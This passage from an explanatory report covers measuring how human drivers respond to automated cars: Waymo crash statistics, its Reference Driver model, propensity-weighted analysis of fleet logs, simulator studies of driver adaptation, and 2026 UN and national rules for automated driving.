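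Crash rates from driverless miles measure the effect of the whole policy among real people, provided that the human drivers in the comparison face similar roads and conditions. But crashes are too rare to reveal most changes in how well the car handles other road users' reactions to it. Waymo had roughly 185 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.7 per million miles. If a software update doubled that rate, the company would need about 13 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the update instead doubled only the crashes that involve a misjudged reaction, and those were one in ten injury crashes, the same test would take more than 900 million miles.

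Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, the first test would take about three weeks and the second more than four years. The company would release many more updates before the second test ended. Developers therefore also need to measure more frequent events, such as how often other drivers yield and how hard they have to brake.

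### Waymo's model of a careful driver

Average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a company may also want to compare its car with a careful driver in the same situation. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a model for this purpose, Reference Driver (ReD), and said it uses ReD to assess how well its own system avoids crashes (Waymo, 2026). NIEON estimates when a person would react, while ReD also determines whether to brake, swerve or do both.

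The research behind it comes from Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe a simulated driver that repeats four steps:

1. It perceives the angle that another vehicle takes up in its view and how fast that angle grows. For a vehicle of width w at distance d, approaching at relative speed v, the growth rate is roughly wv/d². The model cannot detect rates below a threshold, so it notices braking later when the vehicle is further away.
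2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane. If the vehicle breaks a norm, the model stops assuming that it will comply.
3. It measures how badly its current plan fits what it now expects, and adds up this "surprise" over time. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity is higher for plans likely to end in a collision, harsh steering or too small a safety margin, and lower for plans that would provide useful information.

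The model also includes physical limits, such as the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between the pedals. The researchers adjusted its settings by hand to match human data on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path without giving way. They report that it closely reproduced when and how people responded in the simulator studies.

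However, Schumann and colleagues assume that the other vehicle does not react to the driver they are modelling. Their results therefore support using the model as a benchmark for responding to another driver's mistake, but not for merging. A policy could outperform the model in all three situations and still overestimate how many drivers will make room when it merges. Waymo expects the approach can be extended to interactions between road users. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine the benchmark Waymo uses to evaluate itself.

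### What a fleet can learn from its own decisions

Public driving can provide evidence about cause and effect, even though nobody can responsibly brake at random on a public road to see how the driver behind reacts. A deployed fleet makes many decisions, and its logs can show the information the software had for each one. If one car merged and another waited in a similar situation, the outcome for each can help estimate what would have happened if the other had made the same choice.

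Take the earlier merge example, in which the other driver yields to 67.5% of merges imposed without regard to whether that driver is making room. Suppose that the fleet has the detector described there, which is right 80% of the time. The policy merges at random in 90% of cases when the detector reports room and in 10% when it does not. Over 2,000 opportunities, the expected results are:

| Detector reading | Opportunities | Merges | Merges where the other driver yielded |
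|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1,000 | 900 | 756 |
| No room | 1,000 | 100 | 51 |

Simply counting gives a yield rate of 807 out of 1,000, or 80.7%, because the policy mostly merged when conditions looked good. To correct for this, an analyst can give each merge a weight of one divided by the probability that the policy would have merged in that situation. With N for the number of opportunities and x for the detector reading:

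P(yield | do(merge)) ≈ (1/N) × sum of 1 / P(merge | x) over the merges where the other driver yielded

The result is (756/0.9 + 51/0.1) / 2,000 = 67.5%, which is correct. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting. It works here because the policy's choice depended only on chance and the detector's reading, which is in the log. It works even though the detector is often wrong and nobody recorded whether the other driver was really making room. The same correction fails for human merges because the recordings leave out the cues the drivers used.

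The method requires the log to contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If a safety driver or remote operator can intervene, their reasons may be missing from the log. No two camera images are identical, so analysts have to compare simplified descriptions of each scene. If a description omits a cue that the network used, such as a slight widening of the gap, that cue becomes a hidden confounder.

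The logs must also contain enough variation in the car's actions. Many policies always choose the same action for the same input, so every probability in the formula is 0 or 1 and the logs contain no direct comparison between actions. The variation must then come from another source, such as two software versions that make different choices or random sampling inside the planner. In the table, 100 merges without reported room give a yield rate of 51%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With only 10 such merges, the margin would be about 30 points, and with none there would be no estimate.

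Analysts also have to count all merge attempts, including those the car abandons. If the car returns to its lane whenever the other driver refuses to yield, the yield rate among completed merges will be 100%.

Some software faults are, in effect, accidental experiments. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind did nothing to cause it, so that driver's response is close to the response to random braking. Cruise's 7,632 hard-braking events may include such cases. But two of the three causes Cruise listed involved somebody following closely. An analyst would have to separate those events from the others because the follower helped cause the braking.

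A company can also run a proper experiment by installing a new software version on a random half of its cars. It can then compare all the trips made by each half without having to match situations. The company learns which version does better overall, but not which driving decisions made the difference.

### The limits of deliberate variation

Whenever two plans look equally good, a planner could choose between them at random and record the probability it used, which would provide the variation that the method needs. But the people around the car have not agreed to take part and have no practical way to opt out. At a minimum, a company should randomize only between plans it would be willing to defend if the car had chosen them for ordinary reasons. Random hard braking in front of a motorcyclist fails this standard, but the random choice suggested earlier, between merging now and two seconds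 later, can meet it in light traffic.

Under this rule, some of the most useful facts will remain unknown. In the example, the other driver fails to yield in 49% of merges made without reported room. Increasing the number of these merges from 100 to 1,000 would reduce the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to 3, but would also mean cutting in on about 440 more drivers who don't yield. A responsible policy would rarely attempt such merges, so researchers would have to study them in simulators with human drivers and in closed-course trials.

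### How people adapt to automated cars

Even a correct estimate can go out of date, because drivers and pedestrians learn how automated cars behave. Suppose drivers who aren't making room discover that the cars always back off, and the share of them who yield falls from 40% to 20%. The overall yield rate for imposed merges then drops from 67.5% to 57.5%, although the policy hasn't changed. Ma and colleagues recommend that systems recheck stored experience, give it less weight or discard it when conditions change.

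TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) reports the simulator trial mentioned earlier, part of Britain's GATEway project. Before driving, the 60 participants read an information sheet about automated cars. In one task, they had to cross a stream of 20 vehicles travelling at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Either 20% or 80% of the vehicles had a lidar unit on the roof to mark them as automated. All the vehicles behaved identically, so any difference in response had to come from what participants believed about the vehicles.

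On average, participants accepted a gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the vehicles were automated and 4.42 seconds when 80% were. At 20 mph, the difference is less than 2 metres. It was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of many comparisons, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The gap did not differ significantly between people who pulled out in front of an automated car and those who pulled out in front of a human-driven one, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

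In a second task, participants could overtake a slow vehicle by pulling out in front of another car in the next lane. They did so in 36 of 240 drives (15%) when that car was automated and in 9 of 120 (7.5%) when a human was driving it. TRL considered these numbers too small for a reliable statistical comparison, and some participants didn't notice whether the car was automated until it had passed.

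Most participants based their decisions on the size of the gap, and several said they knew little about automated cars. One said that if the cars were sure to brake, "I would just pull out, if I was in a hurry". The sample also included many patient, careful drivers. The study is weak evidence against adaptation because it tested people who had read about automated cars but had never shared a road with them. Residents of cities with robotaxis have had years to learn how the cars behave. Waymo's cars became more assertive in 2025, so drivers who had learned to expect a timid car had to adjust again.

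A company could use its own logs to measure how other drivers adapt to its cars, by tracking how often they yield at the same junctions over time and correcting for changes in its software. Experiments are harder to interpret. If a random half of the fleet drives more assertively, other people can't tell the two halves apart and may become warier of both. The trial would measure how drivers respond to each assertive move, but it could miss the long-term effect of making every car in a city's fleet more assertive. To measure that effect, the company would have to use different versions in different cities.

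Automated cars will also meet one another more often as their share of traffic grows. If cars meet at random and 2% of them are automated, one in 50 of an automated car's encounters is with another automated car, and such meetings make up 0.04% of all encounters. At a 20% share, these figures rise to one in five and 4%. Evidence from the early years therefore mostly concerns how humans react to automated cars. It cannot show what happens when two cautious automated cars wait for each other, as may have happened in Austin, or when cars with the same software make the same mistake at once.

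### What regulators require

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, and must monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after deployment. According to session reports published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

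The forum produced two texts with different legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails; otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

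The European Union's approval rules for automated driving include criteria for judging the results of virtual tests. For merging tests to be credible, the simulated drivers must respond realistically. An assessor should compare how often the simulator's drivers yield to merges like those in the fleet's logs with how often real drivers yielded, after the same correction for the policy's choices.

Regulators have not settled how a company should show that its car matches a competent and careful driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers use a reference driver, such as Waymo's model, an approach based on behaviour, or both. The proposal favours neither approach, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice. If a company relies on a reference driver model that ignores how other road users react to the car, it should therefore have to provide other evidence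 for merges.

National rules are at different stages:

- **United States:** No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement are expected to start adopting the global template after a successful vote, or to give written reasons if they cannot. NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form. They cover automated driving and driver assistance that a human must supervise.
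- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and monitoring vehicles in use. In July 2026, Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, noted that the government still had to write the detailed regulations and guidance.
- **China:** The industry ministry is preparing a mandatory standard that builds on the global template. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will set more detailed technical requirements, both for cars that may ask a driver to take over and for more highly automated ones. By late June, the draft was complete and awaiting approval, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. It includes standardised test scenarios.

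Reports of crashes and other serious events help find faults, but they are a poor measure of how other road users react. A merge that forces another driver to brake hard but hurts nobody may never be reported to a regulator. Even a complete list of such events would not show how many drivers yielded without trouble. Regulators could instead ask companies for yield rates and for the braking their cars cause, broken down by type of manoeuvre and software version.

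The next round of UN work includes the topic of how automated cars interact with other road users. GlobalAutoRegs lists this topic on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, along with end-to-end systems and assessments of the competent and careful driver. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the final drafts.
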